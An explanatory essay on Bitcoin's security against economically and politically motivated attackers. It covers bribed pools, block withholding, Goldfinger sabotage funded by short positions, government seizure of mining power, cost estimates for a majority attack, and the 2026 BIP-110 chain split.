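Large miners may also have reason to pay bribes. According to *Mining Power Destruction Attacks in the Presence of Petty-Compliant Mining Pools* (2025), a pool that pays others to fork away a rival's blocks gains α block rewards on average for each block that goes stale, where α is the pool's share of the mining power. This is because the difficulty falls to make up for the lost block, and the pool finds a fraction α of the replacements. With 27% of the power, it could spend up to $61,000 per stale block and still profit. Unlike a selfish miner, it risks none of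 its own blocks.

### Who controls the power in a pool

In practice, most owners of mining machines let a pool operator decide how to use them, whereas the miners discussed so far decided for themselves. *The Miner's Dilemma* (Eyal, 2014) describes how a pool works. The operator assembles a block and sends it to the members, whose machines search for a valid hash. Members also submit partial solutions, which meet an easier target, to show how much work they are doing. When a member finds a full solution, the operator publishes the block, collects the reward and divides it in proportion to the partial solutions each member submitted.

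A pool's operator chooses which payments go into a block and which earlier block it builds on. D-Central's *Bitcoin Mining Pool Centralization* counted 23 identified pools in the month to mid-June 2026. Foundry found 27% of the blocks, AntPool 19% and F2Pool 12%, so three operators directed 58% of the mining power. Hashrate Index's *Bitcoin Mining Pools Comparison* gave Foundry 31% and AntPool 15%, but the total for the three was the same.

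The number of independent operators may be even smaller. b10c (2025), in *Bitcoin Mining Centralization in 2025*, suspected that several pools merely pass on blocks assembled by AntPool. Protos' *Troubling new Bitcoin research into Bitmain mining proxies* reported that Poolin's and BTC.com's blocks were 99% and 98% similar to AntPool's. Blocks from four other pools, including SpiderPool, were more than 80% similar. If AntPool supplied all six pools in June 2026, it chose the contents of a third of all blocks, and together with Foundry it directed 60% of mining power. The evidence for the last four is weaker, since independent pools that pick the highest-fee transactions from the same queue will also produce similar blocks.

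A pool operator has much less to lose than the members. Suppose Foundry's operator owned no machines and charged a fee of 1%. Three years of fees would come to about 430 block rewards, or $97 million, while the members' machines would be worth $3.1 billion. As Newman points out, such an operator might accept a bribe that a single owner of the same machines would refuse.

Members can leave a pool within minutes by entering another pool's address in their machines' settings. They would have some time to react if pools with 61% of the existing power carried out the attack described earlier. Those pools would need about three hours to find 11.7 blocks, because no new machines would have joined the network.

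But members have to notice what is happening. The jobs a pool sends out contain the hash of the previous block, so anyone who receives them can see which branch the pool is extending. One participant in the discussion b10c collected about the March 2026 fork monitors these jobs and could check most of the other pools, but had never managed to get a working account with Foundry, the largest.

Evidence on how pool members react is mixed. In June 2014, after GHash.IO had produced more than half of Bitcoin's blocks for a day, Eyal reports that the community protested and the pool reduced its share. The pool also publicly promised to stay away from 50%, although it had done nothing wrong beyond growing so large. But Newman notes that few members left F2Pool when it manipulated timestamps on Ethereum for profit, and Protos reports that many Bitcoin miners rarely change pools. Owners can withdraw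 their mining power quickly, but an attacker who needs only three hours may finish before enough of them do.

### Pools that sabotage each other

Pools are also vulnerable to their own members. A member can submit her partial solutions and throw away every full one, so the pool pays her for work that earns it nothing. This attack is called block withholding. Unlike in selfish mining, the withheld blocks are never published.

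A lone saboteur loses money because she shares the pool's losses. Eyal shows that a pool can profit by sending some of its machines to sabotage a rival pool. Suppose pools A and B each have 20% of the power, and A sends a tenth of its machines to infiltrate B. B now splits its income among more machines, and A collects part of it. The infiltrators produce no usable blocks, so the difficulty falls and A's remaining machines find blocks more often.

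The table below shows each pool's income per loyal machine after the difficulty has adjusted, with income without any attack set to 100. The first figure in each cell is pool A's.

| | B does not attack | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A does not attack** | 100 and 100 | 92.8 and 101.1 |
| **A attacks** | 101.1 and 92.8 | 93.8 and 93.8 |

Pool A earns more by attacking, whatever pool B does, and the same is true of B. So both attack, and both end up with less than if neither had. Eyal calls this the miner's dilemma, after the prisoner's dilemma. He proves that for any number of pools, a truce is not an equilibrium if they choose only once whether to attack.

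Pools choose every day whether to attack each other, however, so each can threaten to retaliate. Eyal suggests that this is why such attacks are rarely reported. The truce is fragile because a victim can tell that it is losing blocks but not who is responsible. An attacker can spread its power over many accounts so small that even an honest one would find a full solution only once a year.

*Discouraging Pool Block Withholding Attacks in Bitcoins* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) proposes a different way to divide the rewards, under which a truce is always an equilibrium. But Eyal argues that the threat of attacks may be useful to Bitcoin. If attacks made open pools unprofitable, miners would move to smaller private ones whose members trust each other, and fewer machines would depend on any one operator.

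### Letting owners build their own blocks

Miners can keep a pool's steady income without giving up control of their blocks. Under two newer protocols, DATUM and the job-declaration part of Stratum V2, miners assemble their own blocks and the pool only divides the reward. A pool operator who took a bribe could no longer secretly move miners' machines to another branch. The operator could refuse to pay for their work, but they would notice and could leave.

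Few miners build their own blocks so far. OCEAN, the pool that introduced DATUM, found 2.9% of the blocks in D-Central's count. Owners who build their own blocks must run a full node and keep it well connected, but most of the benefit goes to the network, so adoption is itself a collective-action problem.

If the protocols became common, an attacker would have to bribe many owners instead of three operators. Each owner has her own machines at stake, which makes her harder to bribe than an operator who lives on fees. But a small owner still hardly affects the outcome, so Newman's argument applies fully to her. He adds that Stratum V2 lets machines work on a block that someone else has specified, which would make it easier for willing owners to join an attack.

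## Attackers who gain from the network's failure

Double-spenders and selfish miners both want coins, so a fall in the price hurts them. In 2013, Kroll and colleagues described a sabotage attack, in which the attacker wants the currency to fail because its failure benefits him elsewhere. They called this a Goldfinger attack, after the film villain who plans to make the gold in Fort Knox radioactive so that his own gold becomes more valuable.

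Kroll and colleagues gave three examples of attackers who might gain from Bitcoin's failure. A government agency might want to stop payments for drugs or money laundering. A protest movement might object to the currency on political grounds. A speculator might sell bitcoins short, borrowing and selling them in the hope of buying them back at a lower price, and then cause the price to fall. Kroll and colleagues doubted that protesters could raise the money, and in 2013 nobody could build a large enough short position. They concluded that governments were the most plausible saboteurs. Since then, the markets for betting against Bitcoin have grown enormously.

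### Why mining rewards do not deter a saboteur

Block rewards make honest mining attractive to people who want coins. Someone who gains an outside benefit B from the network's failure will attack if B exceeds the cost of the attack. In the long run, that cost depends on what miners earn, because honest miners buy only as much hash power as their rewards can pay for. Miners' earnings don't limit B, which depends on a government's aims or the size of a bet on the failure. A sabotage attack can therefore be worthwhile even if honest mining is an equilibrium for everyone who mines for income.

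Kroll and colleagues model this as a game between Bond, who represents everyone with a stake in the currency, and Auric, who wants to destroy it. The currency is worth H to Bond, and destroying it is worth B to Auric. Bond first chooses how much to pay miners, C, and Auric can then destroy the currency by spending slightly more than C. If B is less than H, Bond pays miners B and the currency survives. If B is greater than H, saving the currency would cost Bond more than it is worth to him.

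Bond may not know how much Auric wants to destroy the currency. Suppose that H is 100 and that B is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 80. Bond does best to pay 50, which gives the currency a 62.5% chance of survival. Paying 80 would guarantee its survival but leave him only 20. If B could be as high as 400, he would still pay 50, and the chance of survival would drop to 12.5%.

Auric may succeed by bluffing. If holders believe an attack is coming, some will sell, and the price will fall. Mining then pays less, so miners switch off machines, which makes an attack cheaper and frightens more holders. Kroll and colleagues call this a death spiral.

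Bitcoin is weaker than Bond in one respect, because its software fixes the subsidy in advance and nobody can raise it when a threat appears. But the game also leaves out the cost of the attacker's machines, which can be far more than the rewards paid during the attack.

### Bets that turn a loss into a profit

*Rationality is Self-Defeating in Permissionless Systems* (Ford and Böhme, 2019) argues that outside incentives undermine every proof that relies on miners' self-interest. Suppose a network is secure as long as nobody acts at a loss. An attacker can bet against its coin on another market, then attack the network at a loss and make more from the bet than he loses on the attack. He need not be certain of success, because he profits on average if the network is more likely to fail than other traders think. Ford and Böhme conclude that an open network that is secure only against profit-seekers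 is not secure at all.

They rely on three premises:

- Anyone can take part under an anonymous identity, so the police cannot protect the network.
- People outside the network can raise as much money as it is worth, at least for a short time.
- The network would fail, or be more likely to fail, if participants did what the proof assumes they won't do.

The third premise is true of Bitcoin, since a majority attacker can rewrite recent payments. The first is true of the software, which doesn't require participants to identify themselves, but a large attacker would find it hard to stay anonymous. The manufacturer knows who bought the machines, the power company knows who runs them, and the exchange may know who placed the bet. Ford and Böhme accept that their argument may fail where participants have verified identities and can be punished. That exception gives some reassurance about speculators,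 but not about a government acting within its own borders.

The second premise is plausible as regards wealth, but a speculator also needs other traders who will take the opposite side of his bet and can pay when they lose. He needs the price to fall, too. Monero's price rose in the hours after its 18-block reorganisation in 2025, and Bitcoin Gold's rose after its double-spends in January 2020.

The argument therefore shows only that a profitable sabotage attack could exist; one may not be available at any given time. Incentive compatibility is still useful, because a protocol that makes honest mining profitable deters anyone whose outside benefit from an attack is smaller than its cost.

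### What a short seller needs

Suppose a speculator buys machines worth K and sells bitcoins worth S short. If the price falls by a fraction Δ, he gains Δ × S on the bet. By Budish's formula, a permanent price fall of up to 40% reduces the value of the machines by Δ/0.4, so he loses (Δ/0.4) × K. Leaving aside his other costs, he makes a profit if

S > K/0.4 = 2.5K.

The short position an attacker needs doesn't depend on how far the price falls, as long as the fall is no more than 40%. At 2026 rewards, the same formula values all of Bitcoin's mining machines at about $11.4 billion. An outsider who bought as many machines would need a short position of more than $28 billion to offset the machines' loss in value after such a fall. If the price fell to zero, a short position of $11.4 billion would be enough, because the machines can't lose more than their full value.

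A position of this size was impossible until recently. Budish reports that in June 2018, bitcoin futures on the two regulated American exchanges that offered them had an open interest, the total value of outstanding contracts, of about $160 million. By April 2024, open interest was about $9 billion on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange and $24 billion on the major crypto exchanges. *Sabotaging Bitcoin* (DSHR's Blog, 2025) reports later peaks of just under $20 billion and about $56 billion, respectively. Our speculator would need more than a third of those two peaks combined.

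An attacker may not need a majority of the hash power. Dubach, in *Bitcoin Security*, summarises a 2024 paper by Farokhnia and Goharshady, who calculated that an attacker with 30% would have a better than 95% chance of reversing the customary six blocks within 34 days, at a cost of about $2.9 billion. The attack may take less time than that. In Eyal and Sirer's model, a miner with 30% who withholds blocks continuously and loses every tie replaces six or more blocks at once about every three and a half days.

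DSHR's Blog accepts the technical analysis but doubts that anyone could carry out the plan. An outsider would have to add hash power equal to 43% of the existing total to hold 30% of the enlarged network. At late-2025 prices, the machines would cost $6.8 billion before interest. Bitmain has an estimated 82% of the market, and for about two years the attacker would need all of its output beyond what existing miners use for replacements. The attacker would also need 9.5 gigawatts of electricity, nearly twice the planned capacity of Meta's giant data centre in Louisiana.

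The attacker would also struggle to place a large enough bet. DSHR's Blog assumes that the attack lowers the price by 20% and that the attacker wants to earn twice what he spent, which would take a short position of about $83 billion. Just to recover $7.5 billion from a 20% fall, he would need a position of $37.5 billion, or less if he could resell the machines. The $37.5 billion is still about half of the combined peak open interest.

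Speculators usually put down only part of a position's value as collateral. If a short seller puts down a tenth, a price rise of about 8% can wipe out enough of the collateral that the exchange closes the position. DSHR's Blog calculates that short positions opened on the first of nine different months in 2025 would have been closed this way within the month. Our speculator could put down more, but half the value of a $28 billion position is $14 billion, more than the machines cost. Even if his bet succeeds, the exchange may cancel part of his gain because the losing traders can't pay.

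The attack is easier for someone who already controls hash power. A miner with 30% of the machines, worth about $3.4 billion, would need a short position of $8.5 billion to cover the loss in their value. According to DSHR's Blog, such a miner would be caught, but one with old machines might consider the attack as a way to leave the business shortly before a halving.

A pool operator who owns no machines would need a far smaller short position. If he expects $97 million in future fees, a short position of $500 million would cover their loss after a 20% price fall. Among private saboteurs, he has the least to lose inside the network. His main risks are that pool members may notice the attack and leave, and that he may go to prison.

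### What a government can do

A government doesn't need a market that pays out, because it may want the payments to stop for reasons of policy. It can also take control of machines that other people have already bought. If it seizes a fraction s of the network's hash power and uses it against the rest, it only needs to add

1 − 2s

of the original total to equal the remaining miners. According to Schwab Asset Management's *Valuing Crypto Through the Lens of a 51% Attack*, the ten largest publicly traded miners ran 35.4% of Bitcoin's hash power in mid-2026. A government that seized all of their machines would need to add 29% of the original total, instead of the 100% that an outside buyer needs. These companies report their capacity to the American financial regulator, so finding them would not be difficult. Seizing the machines would be harder if they were in several countries.

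An attacker also benefits when honest miners switch off their machines. Bitcoin's hash power fell by 51% between 10 May and 1 July 2021, when China cracked down on mining. At the low point, an attacker needed only about half as many machines to match the honest miners as in May. China did not exploit this, and by the end of 2025 the network had several times as much hash power as three years earlier.

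A government can give orders to pool operators instead of seizing machines. Three operators directed 58% of the hash power in June 2026. Machine owners could leave a pool that obeyed, but they would have to notice the order and find a pool outside the government's reach.

Chip manufacturers are another target. *Merged Bitcoin* (2026) considers an attacker who can control mining machines remotely through a backdoor that the manufacturer installed without the buyers' knowledge. A government with such a backdoor could use honest miners' machines against them without buying or seizing any. The rerouting of mining sites in November 2026 showed that an attacker doesn't need a backdoor to do this.

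### Censorship, empty blocks and deep reorganisations

A government that wants to block certain payments needs to do much less than one that wants to rewrite the blockchain's history. Even a majority of the mining power would not let it take other people's coins.

Any miner can leave a payment out of her own blocks, but this only delays it. If pools with 58% of the power leave it out, the payment waits for one of the other miners to find a block, which takes 24 minutes on average instead of ten. To block it completely, the pools must also refuse to build on any block that contains it. Since they have a majority, their branch will eventually win, and the other miners' blocks will go stale.

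Kroll and colleagues point out that the other miners will leave the payment out too, especially if the majority announces which payments it rejects. Few blocks then go stale, and the censors still collect their subsidies and most of their fees. Censorship may therefore cost them almost nothing, but it works only while they keep their majority.

A majority can stop all payments by publishing empty blocks and ignoring everyone else's. It gives up transaction fees, which were less than 1% of miners' income in 2026, but still collects the subsidy. The coins would soon lose value if nobody could spend them, which would deter an ordinary miner but may be what the saboteur wants.

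Deep reorganisations take the most work. Suppose an outsider has A times the power of the honest miners and wants to replace the last d blocks. He gains A − 1 blocks on them per block interval, so he needs about

d/(A − 1)

intervals to catch up. With 61% of the combined power, A is 1.56. Replacing the last day's 144 blocks would take him 1.8 days, and replacing the last year's would take almost 1.8 years. If he starts a secret branch now and publishes it later, he can undo all payments made in the meantime without having to catch up, but users have no warning until he publishes.

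| Aim | Hash power needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Delay a payment | Any share | Only while the miner leaves it out |
| Block a payment completely | A majority | As long as the ban is to last |
| Stop all payments with empty blocks | A majority | As long as the stoppage is to last |
| Replace six blocks once | 30%, with luck | A few days on average |
| Replace the last day's blocks | 61% | About two days |
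| Replace the last year's blocks | 61% | Nearly two years |

### What a majority would cost

Published estimates of the cost of a majority attack on Bitcoin range from about $6 billion to more than $20 billion. Much of the difference comes from assumptions about what the attacker has to buy.

Farokhnia and Goharshady estimated that enough machines would cost $6.77 billion. They left out electricity and assumed that the attacker could buy the machines at the current price.

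In 2024, Nuzzi, Waters and Andrade questioned whether an attacker could buy enough mining machines. Unchained quotes Nuzzi's objection that the machines "are not for sale", and reports that the researchers simulated how the market would react to a buyer who kept buying. A government could manufacture its own machines, but the researchers thought it could copy only an old model, the Antminer S9. The Block's *Attacks on Bitcoin and Ethereum now 'economically unfeasible'* reports their estimate that producing enough machines would cost more than $20 billion.

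Harvey's estimate in *An Examination of Bitcoin's Structural Shortcomings as Money* (2025) is much lower, at about $6.06 billion. He assumes that the network's hash power is 600 exahashes per second (EH/s; one exahash is 10¹⁸ tries) and that the attacker buys 51% of that amount, or 306 EH/s. This requires 1.53 million machines at $3,000 each, or $4.59 billion. Data centres add $1.34 billion, and a week's running costs add $125 million. Morningstar's *Gold vs. Bitcoin* reports that Harvey considers the risk of such an attack understated.

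But these machines would not give an outsider a majority. The existing miners would still have their 600 EH/s, so the outsider would have 306 out of 906 EH/s, or 34%. Harvey's total would be enough only if the outsider could buy existing miners' machines at the price of new ones. Harvey's figure for the network's hash power also looks too low. *An Examination of Bitcoin's Structural Shortcomings as Money* repeats his estimate, but elsewhere puts the hash power in November 2025 at twice that figure.

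Schwab Asset Management makes a similar calculation for mid-2026. Machines with 51% of the network's 940 EH/s would cost $5.2 billion, and the power supply and buildings would cost almost $10 billion. Schwab points out that adding these machines would enlarge the network, so the attacker would have only 33.8% of it. If the network grew by about 35% a year during two years of building, the attacker's share would be only 22%. That growth rate may be too high, since DSHR's Blog put the hash power at about 1,120 EH/s at the end of 2025, above Schwab's figure for mid-2026. The machine cost may be too low, because Schwab combines the price of a standard Antminer S21 with an output of 270 terahashes per second, while Harvey gives that model's output as 200.

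To compare the two estimates, we can scale both up to the 940 EH/s that an outsider needs to match the honest miners:

| Estimate | Published total | Attacker's actual share | Scaled to match 940 EH/s | Years of mining revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey, 2025 | $6.1 billion | 34% | $19 billion | 1.6 |
| Schwab Asset Management, 2026 | $15 billion | 34% | $29 billion | 2.5 |

The last column uses miners' 2026 income of $227,000 per block, or about $12 billion a year. Most of the remaining difference comes from the cost of sites and power connections. Harvey's estimate of that cost per megawatt is about a sixth of Schwab Asset Management's.

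Even $29 billion is only about a tenth of what the United States spends each year on police, courts and prisons. The attacker could recover part of it by mining honestly until he was ready. If the price stays constant, mining revenue will fall to about $6 billion a year after the halving in 2028, and miners will afford fewer machines. In an interview that ForkLog reported in 2025, the Ethereum developer Justin Drake estimated the cost of an attack at $10 billion. Grant Hummer, who also works on Ethereum, put it at $8 billion and called an attack "virtually certain" if the cost fell to $2 billion. He may be right that a lower cost makes an attack more likely, but we can't predict from the cost alone when somebody will want to attack.

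Time is a bigger obstacle for an attacker than money. Schwab Asset Management assumes an attacker could get half the world's production of new machines, or about 338 EH/s a year. At that rate, matching the present network would take almost three years, even if the network stopped growing. Manufacturers, power companies and other miners would notice long before then.

A short seller's plan fails if it is discovered, because traders will demand a higher price to take the other side of his bet or refuse to take it. A government may not mind being noticed, because if a large mining centre under construction frightens holders into selling, the government has achieved part of its aim before the centre opens, as in the bluff Kroll and colleagues describe. A government can also avoid waiting for new machines by taking control of existing machines or pools.

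### Defences that do not rely on rewards

Developers can write a checkpoint, the hash of an old block, into the software so that nodes reject any branch without that block. If everyone had a checkpoint from yesterday, no attacker could replace an older block, however much hash power they had. But someone has to choose the checkpoint, and an attack may already be under way when they do. Checkpoints also don't stop miners with a majority of the hash power from censoring transactions or mining empty blocks, because neither requires changing an old block.

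Users can manually set their nodes to ignore an attacker's branch. A double-spender then gains nothing, but a saboteur may be satisfied with the confusion and can attack again the next day. Censorship is harder to counter this way, because a block that leaves out a payment breaks no rule and might have come from an honest miner who never received the payment.

Spreading mining across many countries makes it harder for a government to seize a majority of the machines, because it can seize only those within its reach. Owners can also move their machines if a government becomes hostile. But mining can still be concentrated in other ways, since machines in many countries can belong to a few pools and contain chips from one manufacturer.

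*Merged Bitcoin* would reduce the dependence on manufacturers by combining several hash functions whose machines come from different companies. If each function contributes equally, an attacker has to control the machines for about half of them. If he has a 10% chance of controlling any one manufacturer, his chance of success is 10% with a single function and a single manufacturer. With five functions, each with its own manufacturer, he needs at least three, and his chance falls to 0.9%. This assumes that the manufacturers are independent, which they would not be if several were subject to the same government.

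Budish notes that a short seller who attacked the network could face prison and large fines. The exchanges that hold his bet can also freeze his account. The law offers little protection against a government that has authorised the attack, although other governments might retaliate if their citizens lost money.

Changing the hash function would make honest miners' machines as useless as the attacker's. A hash contains no information about whose machine produced it, so the software can't exclude only the attacker's machines.

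This punishment hurts honest miners more than the saboteur. Honest miners would lose about $11 billion of equipment that they expected to use for years. The saboteur may have written off the cost of his machines when he decided to attack, and if he seized or hijacked them, he never paid for them. The threat of this punishment also harms the network even if users never carry it out, because miners will buy fewer machines if they think users might make them worthless.

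### The BIP-110 split

In August 2026, a small group of Bitcoin users changed the hash function after nearly all miners refused to follow their rules. This was a dispute about what the blockchain should store, not an attack by a government, but it shows what such a change involves.

Bitcoin Improvement Proposal 110 (BIP-110) was a plan to temporarily limit how much non-financial data people could put in transactions. Supporters regarded such data as spam, according to Faridi's *Bitcoin Improvement Proposal* (2026). From block 961,632, on 8 August, nodes running the new rules rejected any block that did not signal support for them. Nearly all miners kept producing blocks without the signal, and other nodes accepted these blocks, so the chain split in two.

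The two sides disagree about which of them split from Bitcoin. Dashjr, a developer on the minority side, maintains in *Draft BIP* that the BIP-110 chain is Bitcoin. He writes that the miners' blocks were invalid and that they attempted "a hostile hard fork", and he calls their chain "Spamcoin". Faridi describes the BIP-110 chain as a stalled minority chain that its supporters planned to revive. On that view, Bitcoin continued under its existing rules, and a small group left by adopting stricter ones.

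According to both accounts, the minority chain had stalled. Dashjr estimates that it kept about 0.15% of the previous hash power. Since the difficulty had not changed, a block would have taken more than four days on average, and the next difficulty adjustment was about 25 years away. A miner with 1% of the old hash power could have mined blocks almost seven times as fast as the rest of the chain. Dashjr cites the risk that miners would return and overwhelm the chain as a reason for abandoning the old hash function.

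From block 961,640, the minority switched to BLAKE2b, a hash function that existing Bitcoin machines can't mine. The first new block had to include a newspaper headline from 30 August, so the change came at least three weeks after the split. To get the chain moving again, the developers made that block take about four million times fewer tries to mine. Every user of the chain had to install new software.

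The change removed the threat from Bitcoin's existing machines, but not from anyone with enough hardware suited to BLAKE2b. It was also easier than it would be for Bitcoin as a whole, because nearly all the owners of the old machines were already on the other chain. In a sabotage attack on Bitcoin, honest miners would be among the defenders, and they would have to accept the loss of their equipment or be outvoted by users.

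Faridi also warns of replay, in which a payment signed on one chain is valid on the other too. Without replay protection, a user who spends coins on one chain may unintentionally spend them on both.

### Who decides

All of these defences except spreading the machines require someone to choose the checkpoint, the branch to reject or the new hash function, and most users to agree. Kroll and colleagues therefore argued in 2013 that Bitcoin would need some form of governance, contrary to the common belief among its users that nobody could govern it. They expected the developers of the main software to lead, because users trust them and most rule changes go through their code.

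A government may also be able to get a rule it wants by pressuring a few developers, without buying any mining machines. Kroll and colleagues expected regulators to gain some influence over Bitcoin this way.

They also give the reply that nobody has to obey the developers. Anyone can copy the software, keep the old rules or write new ones, and continue with whoever agrees. Developers can therefore govern only by persuasion, and will lose their following if they act against the wishes of most users.

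BIP-110 supports the reply up to a point. The minority kept its own rules, and nobody could force it to accept the majority's blocks. But it lost nearly all of its hash power and had to replace its mining method to continue. The freedom to leave protects people from rules they reject, including rules a government imposes on developers. It is much less useful in a sabotage attack, when the defenders need almost everyone to choose the same branch quickly. If they split into several groups, each with its own chain and claim to the name, the saboteur may succeed without attacking again.
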